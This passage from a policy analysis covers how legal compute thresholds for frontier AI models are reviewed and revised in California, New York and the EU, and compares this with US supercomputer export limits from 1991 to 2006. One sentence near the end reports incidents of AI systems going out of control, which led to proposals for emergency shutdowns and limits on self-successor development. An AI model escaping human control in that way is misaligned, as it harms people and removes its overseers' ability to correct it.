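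In all of these laws, the existing threshold stays in force if nobody acts. Lawmakers could instead have made it rise by a set percentage each year unless the agency decided otherwise, or lapse without a fresh decision. A lapse would have been risky because a late regulation would have left developers with no duties. An automatic rise would have limited the number of covered models, but it could have released developers from their duties just as training became more efficient.

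A yearly deadline also helps less than it appears to, because the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year. To set a threshold that would last until the next regulation, an agency would have had to forecast that growth, not just adjust the number to the models already released.

### The arguments over agency power

The arguments for giving an agency this power were mostly practical. BIS wrote that it expected to update the technical conditions because of advances in technology, and SB 1047 gave the same reason for its yearly regulations. An agency can also collect evidence through surveys and public comments, and it can change one figure without needing time in a crowded legislative session.

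Some critics objected to compute itself as a measure, and updating the number cannot fix that problem. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for a similar reason. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he was concerned that the bill regulated models by size and cost rather than by the risk of how people use them, so it would miss small models in dangerous settings. The Government Operations Agency could have chosen a different size, but it had no power to replace size with another test.

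An early version of SB 1047 partly used such a test. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models that a developer could reasonably expect to perform similarly. The second category would have covered more efficient models without new regulation, but developers would have had to predict performance before training. Legislators replaced it with the compute and cost thresholds and left the agency to update them.

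Other objections were about how much an agency could change. Lawmakers removed a similar power for the attorney general from a draft of SB 53. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says this was one of several changes they made to address opposition concerns. In New York, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports, Hochul complained that the first version of the RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Her complaint was about the bill's duties rather than about agencies, and the amended Act still gives the Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power.

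Companies have reason to worry about a definition that an agency can rewrite every year, because training a large model takes months of planning. SB 1047 partly addressed this with a cost floor, which guaranteed that a developer spending less than $100 million on a new model would stay outside the law unless it was fine-tuning a model the law already covered. Lawmakers could have given larger developers some protection too by limiting how low or high the agency could set the compute threshold and requiring several months' notice before a new one applied. The agency would then have had less freedom to respond to a sudden change in training methods, but it could still have corrected a number that was clearly out of date.

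## California's yearly review and recommendation

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and advise the Legislature on whether to change them, but it gives no agency the power to rewrite them. The department's first report is due by January 1, 2027. The details below follow Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the section that creates this duty.

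### What the Department reviews

The Department's usual work is approving and overseeing the state's own information technology projects. Under section 22757.14, it must assess recent evidence and recommend "whether and how to update" three definitions, each with its own target:

- **Frontier model** now means a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The definition should apply to models at the frontier of AI development.
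- **Frontier developer** now means anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has used or intends to use that much computing. The definition should apply to developers who are themselves at the frontier.
- **Large frontier developer** now means a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The definition should apply to well-resourced developers.

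The frontier moves as the leading models grow, so the target for frontier models will usually point to a higher threshold. But one reason the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) gave for the yearly review was more efficient training, which favors a lower threshold. A dangerous model trained with little compute would still not be "at the frontier" if it were well behind the leading models. The Legislature seems to have accepted this gap, since one of the findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53 is that such models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that additional legislation may be needed then.

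The Department can recommend more than a new numerical threshold. The definition of a frontier model specifies which computing counts, so the Department could propose changing that and perhaps adding an estimation method. According to the committee, it could also propose criteria based on capabilities. This follows the advice of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts whom Governor Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047. As the committee quotes it, the report called for mechanisms to update the values and "to change the metrics altogether". The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on a draft of that report, warned that numerical thresholds were particularly likely to become obsolete.

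Some descriptions overstate what the Department can do. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, writes that the Department "can update this definition", but section 22757.14 only lets it recommend an update. *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, calls the law "designed to evolve", which is true only if legislators act on the Department's recommendations.

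### The five factors

In making its recommendations, the Department must take five things into account:

1. similar thresholds in international standards or in federal law, guidance or regulations
2. input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
3. how far a person can determine, before starting to train or deploy a model, whether the definition will cover them
4. how complex it is to determine who and what is covered
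5. whether people outside the company can verify the answer

For the last three factors, the Department is to aim for earlier and simpler determinations "if possible", and for more verifiable ones. The statute does not rank the factors. Its wording on federal law is stronger, because the Department "shall align" with a definition in a federal law or regulation as far as that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53.

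That duty has had little to apply to so far, since Executive Order 14110 is no longer in force and Commerce never finalized its rule. It could become difficult to carry out if the federal government adopts a different kind of test. *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 asking companies to submit frontier models for voluntary review. Whether the order covers a model depends on the model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* explains that the benchmarking will be classified, and argues that developers should be able to predict before training ends whether their model will be subject to review.

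A voluntary program under an executive order is probably not "a federal law or regulation". But if a later regulation made the same test binding, aligning with it would conflict with the factors on advance knowledge and verification by outsiders. The Great American AI Act would cause less conflict. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the Act as a bipartisan draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and Tech Policy Press reports that it uses the figure of 10^26.

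None of the factors mentions the laws of other states. New York's RAISE Act currently has the same counting rule as SB 53, so a change in California alone would give developers two different tests. The Department would have to consider that problem only if someone raised it in the public input.

### Testing a proposal to count every rollout

The Department might, for example, consider recommending that developers count every rollout generated during reinforcement learning, including those they discard. SB 53 already counts computing used for reinforcement learning but doesn't specify how much of the process that covers.

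A hypothetical model has 3 × 10^11 active parameters and is pre-trained on 4.8 × 10^13 tokens, which uses 8.64 × 10^25 operations. The developer plans to generate 20 trillion tokens of rollouts and train on a quarter of them. The last column shows how many rollout tokens would bring the model's total to 10^26 operations under each rule, if the developer still trained on a quarter of them.

| What counts besides pre-training | Total with 20 trillion tokens | Covered? | Rollout tokens needed to reach 10^26 |
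|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.64 × 10^25 | No | Never reached |
| Updates only | 9.54 × 10^25 | No | About 30 trillion |
| Updates and the rollouts used for them | 9.84 × 10^25 | No | About 23 trillion |
| Updates and all rollouts | 1.07 × 10^26 | Yes | About 13 trillion |

The Department's general instruction supports the full count, because the definitions must "accurately reflect technological developments" and the growth of reinforcement learning is one of the main developments since legislators chose 10^26.

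One reason against the full count is that developers may not know in advance whether they will pass the threshold, because they can extend reinforcement learning once they see the results. A developer that planned 12 trillion tokens of rollouts and then extended the run to 14 trillion would pass it partway through. The same problem arises at higher totals under the other two rules that count reinforcement learning. Only counting pre-training alone would avoid it, and the Legislature would have to remove reinforcement learning from the definition to allow that.

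Counting only pre-training is also the simplest rule. But if reinforcement learning counts at all, it is usually easier for a developer to include every rollout than to separate the ones it used, because it can add up the chip time for the whole stage, as the Thomson developers did. The definition would still need to address abandoned runs and judge models.

Pre-training compute is the easiest to verify, because anyone can estimate it when a developer publishes its model's size and training data. Rollouts are harder to check, because a cloud company's records of chip use do not necessarily show whether the chips were generating rollouts or serving customers. Outsiders would have even more trouble finding out which rollouts a developer had discarded.

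Counting every rollout would bring California closer to the better reading of the European Commission's guidelines. The advantage is modest because the guidelines are not binding and EU law is not obviously an "international standard". No federal statute or regulation settles whether every rollout should count.

If legislators keep reinforcement learning in the count, a full count is simpler and easier to verify than a partial one. Choosing between a full count and counting pre-training alone is harder, because counting pre-training alone does best on all three practical factors but leaves out a growing share of the work that makes models capable.

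The Department could reduce the conflict by recommending two tests. For example, the law could cover a model if its pre-training alone exceeded 8 × 10^25 operations, or if its total, including all rollouts, exceeded 10^26. The developer in the example would then know before starting that the law applied. But the definition would be more complex, and the lower threshold would cover some models whose developers did little reinforcement learning and whose totals never reached 10^26.

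### Models built on other models

Curl raises two other problems for the Department. The first is whether a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model must count the original developer's compute. He thinks the statute seems to require this. Airbnb could then become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, although its business has nothing to do with advancing AI. If the original compute didn't count, companies such as Cursor and Harvey could offer near-frontier models without being covered by the law.

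The definition of a frontier developer weakens the Airbnb example, because it depends on how much computing the person "has used, or intends to use", and a company that only fine-tunes a model uses very little. But the definition also refers to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the original training run, so Curl's reading remains possible. The Department could recommend adding a sentence to the law to settle the question.

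Curl suggests counting the cumulative compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would serve the aim of covering developers who are themselves at the frontier, but it would make the definition less simple, because someone would have to decide when an AI business is substantial. Neither a company that fine-tunes Qwen nor a regulator could calculate the cumulative total with confidence, because Alibaba did not disclose the model's training compute.

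The second problem Curl raises is distillation. A developer could train a large model and distill it into a smaller one that stays below the threshold, so he suggests that the Department may need to add the teacher model's compute to the student's. The same lack of disclosure would make this difficult when the teacher belongs to another company. Adding the teacher's compute would also move California away from the Commission's guidelines, which exclude the compute used to train the parent model.

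### How the attorney general lost the power

SB 53 originally dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a notice dated July 9, 2025, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, announced amendments that would expand the bill to make the largest AI companies disclose their safety practices.

That version let the attorney general decide by regulation which developers the law covered. According to a July analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a "large developer" would at first have been anyone who had trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. From January 1, 2027, the attorney general would have defined the term. If no regulation had been adopted by then, the 10^26 definition would have applied until one was.

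The attorney general would have weighed much the same five factors, but would not have had to align with federal definitions. This power was broader than the one in SB 1047, which covered only two compute figures. Because the attorney general could have rewritten the definition, a regulation could probably have specified which rollouts count.

The July version would also have let the attorney general include only well-resourced developers at the frontier. Covering other developers would have required new legislation, and the attorney general would have had to send the Legislature a proposal promptly after finding that they might create substantial catastrophic risk. Section 22757.14 contains no equivalent duty.

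Amendments of September 5, 2025 gave the Act its present form, according to the California Legislature. They removed the attorney general's power and gave the Department of Technology its advisory role. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this change among several concessions to the bill's opponents. Legislators also dropped mandatory audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

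The analysis does not identify who objected to the attorney general's power, or why. The bill's registered opponents included the Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended. The analysis quotes a joint letter from these three, which does not mention the power. But the letter is about the September version, and legislators had already removed the power by then, so the letter is little evidence of the groups' earlier position.

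One possible objection is that the attorney general would have both decided whom the law covered and brought the cases against them. The Department of Technology has no such conflict, but its recommendations are not binding.

The joint letter objects to the revenue test, arguing that small companies can build risky models and citing DeepSeek. It also quotes the expert report's warning against thresholds based on developer size. The Department can consider that criticism, but the statute directs it to keep the definition of "large frontier developer" aimed at well-resourced companies, so a proposal to stop considering resources altogether would be hard to reconcile with that instruction.

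### From a report to a new definition

The Department fulfills its legal duty when it sends its report to the Legislature. Legislators do not have to hold a hearing or a vote on the report, and they can change the definitions without a recommendation.

To change a definition, a legislator has to introduce a bill amending section 22757.11, which contains the three definitions. Committees in each house can amend or stop the bill. It then needs the votes of 41 of the 80 Assembly members and 21 of the 40 senators. The Governor can sign the bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature. The Legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house.

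An ordinary bill that passes in 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028. An urgency bill can take effect immediately, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house. Legislators can still rewrite definitions quickly if a suitable bill is already going through the legislature. For example, Newsom signed SB 53 24 days after the September amendments.

If the Legislature does not act on the report, the existing definitions stay in force. Neither the 10^26 threshold nor the $500 million figure expires or adjusts automatically. Orrick notes that more models could pass the compute threshold as technology and investment advance, so the law could gradually cover developers who are no longer near the frontier. The Department would have to report again the following January. The State of California's register entry, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists a due date for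 every year to 2039 and gives no end date for the duty.

The statute sets no penalty if the Department's report is late. A court could probably order the Department to produce it, since the duty is mandatory, but probably could not tell the Department what to recommend.

State officials may be able to clarify the existing wording in the meantime. Curl argues that they should resolve ambiguities early instead of leaving them to years of litigation. The attorney general, who enforces SB 53, could announce how they interpret "computing for" reinforcement learning. That statement would not bind the courts and could not change the number.

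### Weeks before the first deadline

The California Department of Technology asked for public input during the first half of 2026. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page provided a form with a separate field for each definition. The Department promised to review only input received before June 1. It also offered a mailing list and information sessions on how to submit input.

The Department told contributors to leave out confidential and proprietary information and said that it might publish every response with the submitter's name. This makes the process more open but limits what the Department can learn, because developers of closed frontier models could not use the form to share unpublished reinforcement-learning figures in confidence.

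No draft recommendations, responses or final report appear to have been published before December. The state's register listed no filing in early August, but a report filed shortly before the deadline would still be on time.

Meanwhile, other parts of the state government were working on broader changes. In September 2026, after alarm over incidents in which AI systems went out of control, Newsom ordered agencies to develop new safety plans, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology, published the resulting recommendations on November 16 as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that the recommendations need legislation to take effect.

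This proposal is separate from the report that section 22757.14 requires. The Governor's office summarized it in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It calls for mandatory standards, independent testing, power to order an emergency shutdown, and limits on AI that develops its own successors. Neither that notice nor CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* mentions a change to the three definitions.

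The proposals could still make the definitions more important. The Governor's notice says the baseline standards would apply to all AI companies, while UA.News describes them as duties for major developers of advanced models. If legislators use SB 53's terms to decide who is covered, passing 10^26 operations could expose a developer to audits and shutdown orders as well as the current duties to publish and report. Companies would then have more reason to dispute which rollouts count toward the threshold.

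One recommendation would also require developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters. If an AI agent runs reinforcement learning on a new model, that computing might also count toward the model's training total, but computing an agent uses to read papers or plan experiments probably would not. Legislators would therefore need to define this quantity separately from training compute.

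No California law passed in 2026 appears to have changed the three definitions. The two new laws closest to the subject are SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The Governor's notice describes both without mentioning the compute threshold. The Legislature's 2026 session ended on August 31, and the deadline for signing bills was September 30, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

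Legislators could introduce new bills starting December 7, more than three weeks before the Department's report was due. A bill to change the definitions would probably go to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra instead of Newsom. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, includes the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

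## An earlier test: revising computer performance limits in US export law

From August 1991 to April 2006, US export rules used a formula for a computer's speed to determine which computers required an export license. As computers got faster, the government raised the limit seven times and eventually replaced the formula. Records show how long it took to make each increase and to replace the formula.

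### What MTOPS measured

The formula calculated a computer's "composite theoretical performance", in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). This was a peak speed based on the hardware's design, so it didn't depend on what anyone ran on the machine.

The US government wanted to keep fast computers away from foreign weapons programs, which could use them to design nuclear weapons and simulate tests. In 1992 the Commerce Department required a license to export any computer above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), according to the Congressional Research Service report *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

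From 1996 the limit depended on the destination. Most of the later argument concerned "tier 3", a group of countries that included China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. Selling them a computer required a license if it exceeded 7,000 MTOPS, or 2,000 if the buyer was military. A company could ship a computer between those two limits without a license by claiming a civilian use and user.

Within two years, that gap led federal investigators to look into whether IBM and Silicon Graphics had shipped computers in this range to nuclear weapons sites in Russia and China, according to *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* by the Wisconsin Project, an arms-control group. The group had recommended that Congress require licenses for every such sale above 2,000 MTOPS.

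### The 1998 Act and its waiting period

Congress chose a compromise in the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998, which President Clinton signed on November 18, 1997. An exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier-3 country. The department then had 24 hours to tell four other agencies. If any of the five agencies objected in writing within ten days, the exporter needed a license.

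The president could raise the 2,000 figure by sending Congress a report. Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, which reproduces the provision, lists what the report must cover:

- how far computers between the old and new levels are available from other countries
- all potential military uses of computers at the new level
- how those uses would affect US national security

At first, a new level could not take effect until 180 days after the report, though the administration had wanted 30 to 60 days. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, expected computing power to grow quickly and told the Wisconsin Project that "the absurdity of this provision will become obvious within a short period of time". By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, so a fixed level of 2,000 would have required notices for ordinary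 office machines.

HPCwire's *News Briefs* (2000) reported that the Senate voted 86 to 11 in July 2000 to cut the wait from 180 days to 60. The change became law on October 30, but it covered only levels that the president submitted on or after that date. An increase that Clinton had announced on August 30 therefore still had to wait 180 days to take full effect, until about February 26, 2001. In January 2001, with nearly seven weeks of that wait left, he announced a limit three times as high.

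The 2,000 figure also appeared in a separate section of the Act that required the Commerce Department to check on exported computers after delivery. The president had no power to raise it there, so Congress had to amend the Act in October 1999 to make both figures change together. Commerce had a similar problem in its own regulations. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the agency admitted that it had "repeatedly overlooked" a figure of 500 MTOPS in a section on processing license applications, although it had raised the main limit several times.

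### Seven increases in eight years

The table follows McLoughlin and Fergusson's account of the license limit. For 1996 onward, it shows the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3. In 2000, the government stopped using a separate limit for military buyers.

| Date of rule or announcement | License needed above (MTOPS) | Multiple of previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
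| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

The seven increases span 95 months and were about 16 months apart on average, but they were very unevenly spaced. The limit stayed the same for three and a half years after January 1996, and then the government raised it five times, on average seven and a half months apart.

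From 1992 to 2002 the limit rose nearly a thousandfold, roughly doubling every year. At that rate, the appropriate limit would grow by about 40% during a 180-day wait and about 12% during a 60-day wait. Shortening the wait therefore helped, but even the longer wait was tolerable as long as someone kept starting the process.

At first, the notification level changed separately from the license limit. In July 1999, Clinton reported an increase to 6,500 MTOPS, which took effect about six months later. In February 2000, he reported another increase, to 12,500 MTOPS, which took effect on August 14.

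The last increase was the quickest, taking about seven months from request to effect. The Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an industry group, asked for a higher limit in an August 2001 letter. President Bush announced one in January 2002, and it took effect on March 5.

### What the GAO found

The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the president's reports and repeatedly found them inadequate. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) concluded that the July 1999 report did not fully address what the Act required. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001), testimony on the increase to 85,000 MTOPS, objected that the president's report did not cover all the significant military uses of the computers newly freed from export controls or assess how those uses would affect national security.

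The increase to 190,000 had the same weaknesses and also relied on a wrong forecast. The president's report predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, and named ten companies as suppliers. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only one was making such a server. Commerce officials had relied on information from industry and had not formally studied foreign supply, which they said they lacked the resources to do. Defense officials told GAO that the administration chose 190,000 based on the market and what it believed it could control, not on the military uses of the computers.

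There was little commercial urgency either. Commerce received 16 license applications in 2001 for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one.

Commerce disagreed with GAO and said it had reviewed the matter thoroughly. The State Department accepted that the report had shortcomings but thought its main conclusion was sound, because buyers could link smaller computers together to get the same computing power.

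GAO's most serious criticism of the measure itself concerned such clusters. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system ineffective because it rated individual machines, so a country could buy many computers below the limit and connect them to get more computing power than the rules allowed in a single machine. Changing the limit wouldn't have solved this unless the government had lowered it far enough to cover ordinary computers.

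Two years later, GAO was more cautious about clusters. It cited a Defense Department analysis that found a cluster did not match a stand-alone high-performance computer, and it noted that some countries had trouble building and running clusters. GAO's earlier and later views can both be correct, because a cluster that is awkward to use can still weaken the controls. But the later view makes it harder to say how much clusters had weakened the controls.

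### Replacing the measure

MTOPS also ranked computers badly. The formula counted arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap processors had been designed to do quickly for sound and video. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, this overstated their power for scientific work by up to a factor of two. Vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers at once, were rated too low by comparison. These were the machines of greatest military interest.

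Raising the limit could not correct that ranking. Suppose the formula rated ordinary computers at twice their true speed and rated vector machines accurately. To exempt an ordinary computer with a true speed of 100,000, the government would need a limit of at least 200,000, which would also exempt a vector machine with a true speed of 190,000.

People had been suggesting alternatives since 1999. Some wanted to count processors, and others wanted a more elaborate formula that included memory or connection speed. The bureau found that every proposal either raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

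The replacement was "adjusted peak performance" (APP), which took effect on April 24, 2006. Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) sets out the calculation:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is the peak rate at which each processor adds and multiplies floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. W is a weight, 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second. This is still a speed, unlike the FLOP counts in AI laws, which are totals. The new license limit for tier 3 was 0.75 WT.

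For example, an ordinary AMD processor of the time ran at 2.6 billion cycles per second and completed two operations per cycle. That gives a peak rate of 0.0052 trillion operations per second, and a weighted rate of 0.00156 WT. The guide applies the formula to several systems:

| System | APP (WT) | Above 0.75 WT? |
|---|---|---|
| Ethernet cluster of four-processor AMD computers, any number of them | 0.006 | No |
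| Cray XT3 with 1,024 AMD processors of the same speed | 1.6 | Yes |
| Cray X1E with 16 vector processors | 0.26 | No |
| Cray X1E with 1,024 vector processors | 16.6 | Yes |

The first two rows show that the new measure did not capture clusters either. An XT3 with 481 processors would exceed the limit because its processors share a specially designed network, whereas a cluster on standard Ethernet was rated as just one of its computers, however many it contained. According to the guide, this was consistent with practice under the old formula. The government had decided to concentrate on specialized machines it could still control, and it set the limit at 0.75 WT partly because Chinese organizations had already built powerful clusters from ordinary parts.

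The switch also relaxed the controls. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) found that 28 of the 29 computers Commerce had licensed with extensive conditions since the 2002 increase would no longer need a license. GAO could not establish why the agencies had chosen 0.75 over other limits, because they had not documented their steps. The Defense Department replied that computing changed too fast for anyone to analyze every military use. That may be true, but GAO pointed out that the administration had not asked Congress to drop the requirement.

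### How long the new measure took

The government revised the performance limit much faster than it revised the way it measured performance. A Stanford study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned concluded in November 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. The new measure took effect more than ten years later.

A fairer starting point is December 2000, when GAO recommended that Commerce convene experts to consider a replacement, which Commerce did in 2004. In April 2005 the government proposed the new limit in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate controls on arms and on goods with military uses. The group agreed in December 2005, and the rule followed in April 2006, five years and four months after GAO's recommendation. The government had taken about one-ninth as long to reach 190,000 MTOPS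 after the industry's letter.

The need for international agreement explains only part of the difference. The United States raised the number to 190,000 without waiting for its Wassenaar partners, whose limit was still 28,000, but it wanted their consent for the new formula. The group took only about eight months to agree to the formula, while more than four years had passed before the United States proposed it. For some of that time, the official review had no deadline and no formal terms of reference.

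Nearly all the delay came before the 60-day wait, while officials and manufacturers looked for a formula that was accurate enough, simple to calculate and possible to audit. The president sent his report on the new measure to Congress on February 3, 2006, and the rule took effect 80 days later.

Uncertainty about the law may have added to the delay. The 1998 Act lets the president set a new "composite theoretical performance level", which suggests that the president can change the number but not the formula. In 2002 Commerce told GAO that replacing MTOPS would require a change in the statute. The House of Representatives rejected a repeal of the Act's computer provisions in May 2003, by 217 votes to 207, and the Act still refers to MTOPS. In 2006 the administration replaced MTOPS without a change in the statute and reported the new measure to Congress under the existing procedure. GAO criticized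 the justification for the new limit that year, but did not dispute the power to change the formula. Most exporters gained from the change, so they had little reason to challenge it in court.

The limit stayed at 190,000 for more than four years while the search for a new formula went on. It had been raised five times in the preceding two and a half years. Being able to raise the limit easily had probably also reduced the pressure to replace the formula, since each increase gave exporters what they immediately wanted.

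### What carries over to training compute

The ranking problem carries over most directly to training compute. Suppose one developer uses 9 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and 6 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, while another uses 1.1 × 10^25 for pre-training only. The first model has the larger total, but if the law counted only pre-training, the second would rank higher, and no threshold could cover the first without also covering the second. A power to amend the threshold, such as the one SB 1047 would have given a California agency, cannot correct this error.

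The clustering problem applies much less to training compute. Export officials had to decide whether a group of connected computers was one machine. Training compute is counted for each model, so a developer adds up the operations on every chip used to train it, however the chips are connected. The closest equivalent is distillation, because a distilled model's own total may leave out much of the computing behind its abilities.

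A machine's speed is also easier to establish than the amount of compute used in training. An exporter could usually work out APP from the manufacturer's published specifications before shipping, and the figure did not depend on how the buyer used the computer. An ordinary machine exactly at the 2006 limit performed 2.5 trillion operations per second at its peak. At that speed, it would need about 127,000 years to perform 10^25 operations, but the export rules would treat it the same however long it ran. Training compute keeps rising for as long as the developer continues training, and outsiders depend largely on the developer's records to measure it.

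Officials raised the export limit as the market advanced because an American license requirement protected very little once foreign companies sold equally fast computers. A training threshold, by contrast, is meant to identify capable models, and a model does not become harmless just because many companies can afford to train one. The export record therefore does not show that AI thresholds should rise as fast as hardware improves.

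Regulators may also need to change a measure more than once. APP ignored arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits because such arithmetic had inflated the old ratings. A chip that could work only in the 8-bit and 16-bit formats that Nvidia used for reinforcement learning would therefore have an APP of zero, however quickly it trained models.

When Commerce introduced APP, it had to convert several lesser limits it did not mean to change. It looked for a processor whose old rating matched the old limit, calculated that processor's APP and rounded up. An old limit of 6 MTOPS, close to the speed of Intel's 386 chip, became 0.00001 WT. Legislators who changed the scope of the training count could do something similar by recalculating the totals of models near the old threshold. They would need separate figures for each stage of training, which developers might not have kept.

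## How long revisions take, and what can work without one

If the European Commission began drafting a new compute threshold in early January 2027, it could apply from early October. A change based on California's first yearly review would normally take effect in January 2028, 19 months after the deadline for public input. Developers will meanwhile train larger models and find ways to get more capability from less compute, so a new rule may be out of date by the time it takes effect.

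### Two calendars

Most of the EU procedure has no legal time limit, so any estimate depends on assumptions. In the fast case below, the Commission spends two months drafting the act and consulting national experts, one month collecting public feedback, and three months revising and adopting the text. In the slow case, drafting takes three months longer, and the Parliament or the Council extends the objection period from three months to six. The new threshold applies as soon as the objection period ends.

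| EU delegated act | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting begins | Early January 2027 | Early January 2027 |
| Commission publishes the draft for feedback | Early March 2027 | Early June 2027 |
| Commission adopts the act | Early July 2027 | Early October 2027 |
| New threshold applies | Early October 2027 | Early April 2028 |
| Total | 9 months | 15 months |

The California calendar assumes that legislators take up the first report immediately and pass an ordinary bill.

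| California amendment | Date |
|---|---|
| Deadline for public input | June 1, 2026 |
| Department's report due | January 1, 2027 |
| Legislator introduces a bill | February 2027 |
| Both houses pass it | September 2027 |
| Governor signs it | October 2027 |
| New definition takes effect | January 1, 2028 |

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on November 5, 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold each year, somewhat faster than the fourfold rate in older estimates. At that rate, the compute used in the largest training runs would grow by a factor of 5^(m/12) over m months.

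| Route | Time | Growth in the largest runs |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, at the pace of 2025 | 87 days | 1.5 times |
| EU delegated act, fast case | 9 months | 3.3 times |
| California urgency bill, in effect by May 2027 | 11 months | 4.4 times |
| EU delegated act, slow case | 15 months | 7.5 times |
| California ordinary bill | 19 months | 13 times |
| California ordinary bill, passed a year later | 31 months | 64 times |

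The guidelines are the fastest route, but they cannot change the threshold.

Growth in training compute may slow. Frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, a limit developers would reach around 2027. If nothing replaced the growth in training time, compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year (5 ÷ 1.4), and the two EU figures would fall to 2.6 and 4.9. Developers could instead make up the difference by using more chips.

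The formal steps may take less time than the work that precedes them. The Commission planned to tell member states about an update to the threshold in September 2025, more than 15 months before the start of this hypothetical calendar. Most of the time the US government spent on the 2006 export formula also came before the formal procedure began.

If a threshold is meant to keep pace with the leading models, a recommended number goes out of date during a delay, just as the current one does. Erben and colleagues published their recommendation of 10^26 on October 10, 2025. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, it will be 25 times greater by October 2027, and the equivalent threshold would be 2.5 × 10^27.

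### What an outdated threshold covers and misses

An outdated threshold can cover models that are no longer advanced, because ordinary training runs have grown past it. At the same time, it can miss some capable models, because developers have learned to build them with less counted compute.

Epoch AI has identified 33 published models that it estimates used at least 10^25 operations. It lists another 22 that it believes used fewer, though it can't rule them out. The newest models in the count date from mid-2025, so the present total must be higher. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. For eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gives no figure and bases its judgment on the models' quality and the developers' computing resources.

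Only forecasts are available for later years. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, project the total compute available for AI and assume that 30% to 40% of it goes into training released models. They divide this training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in parentheses. The first two forecasts are running totals, while the last counts only models released in that year.

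| Year | Total above 10^25 | Total above 10^26 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

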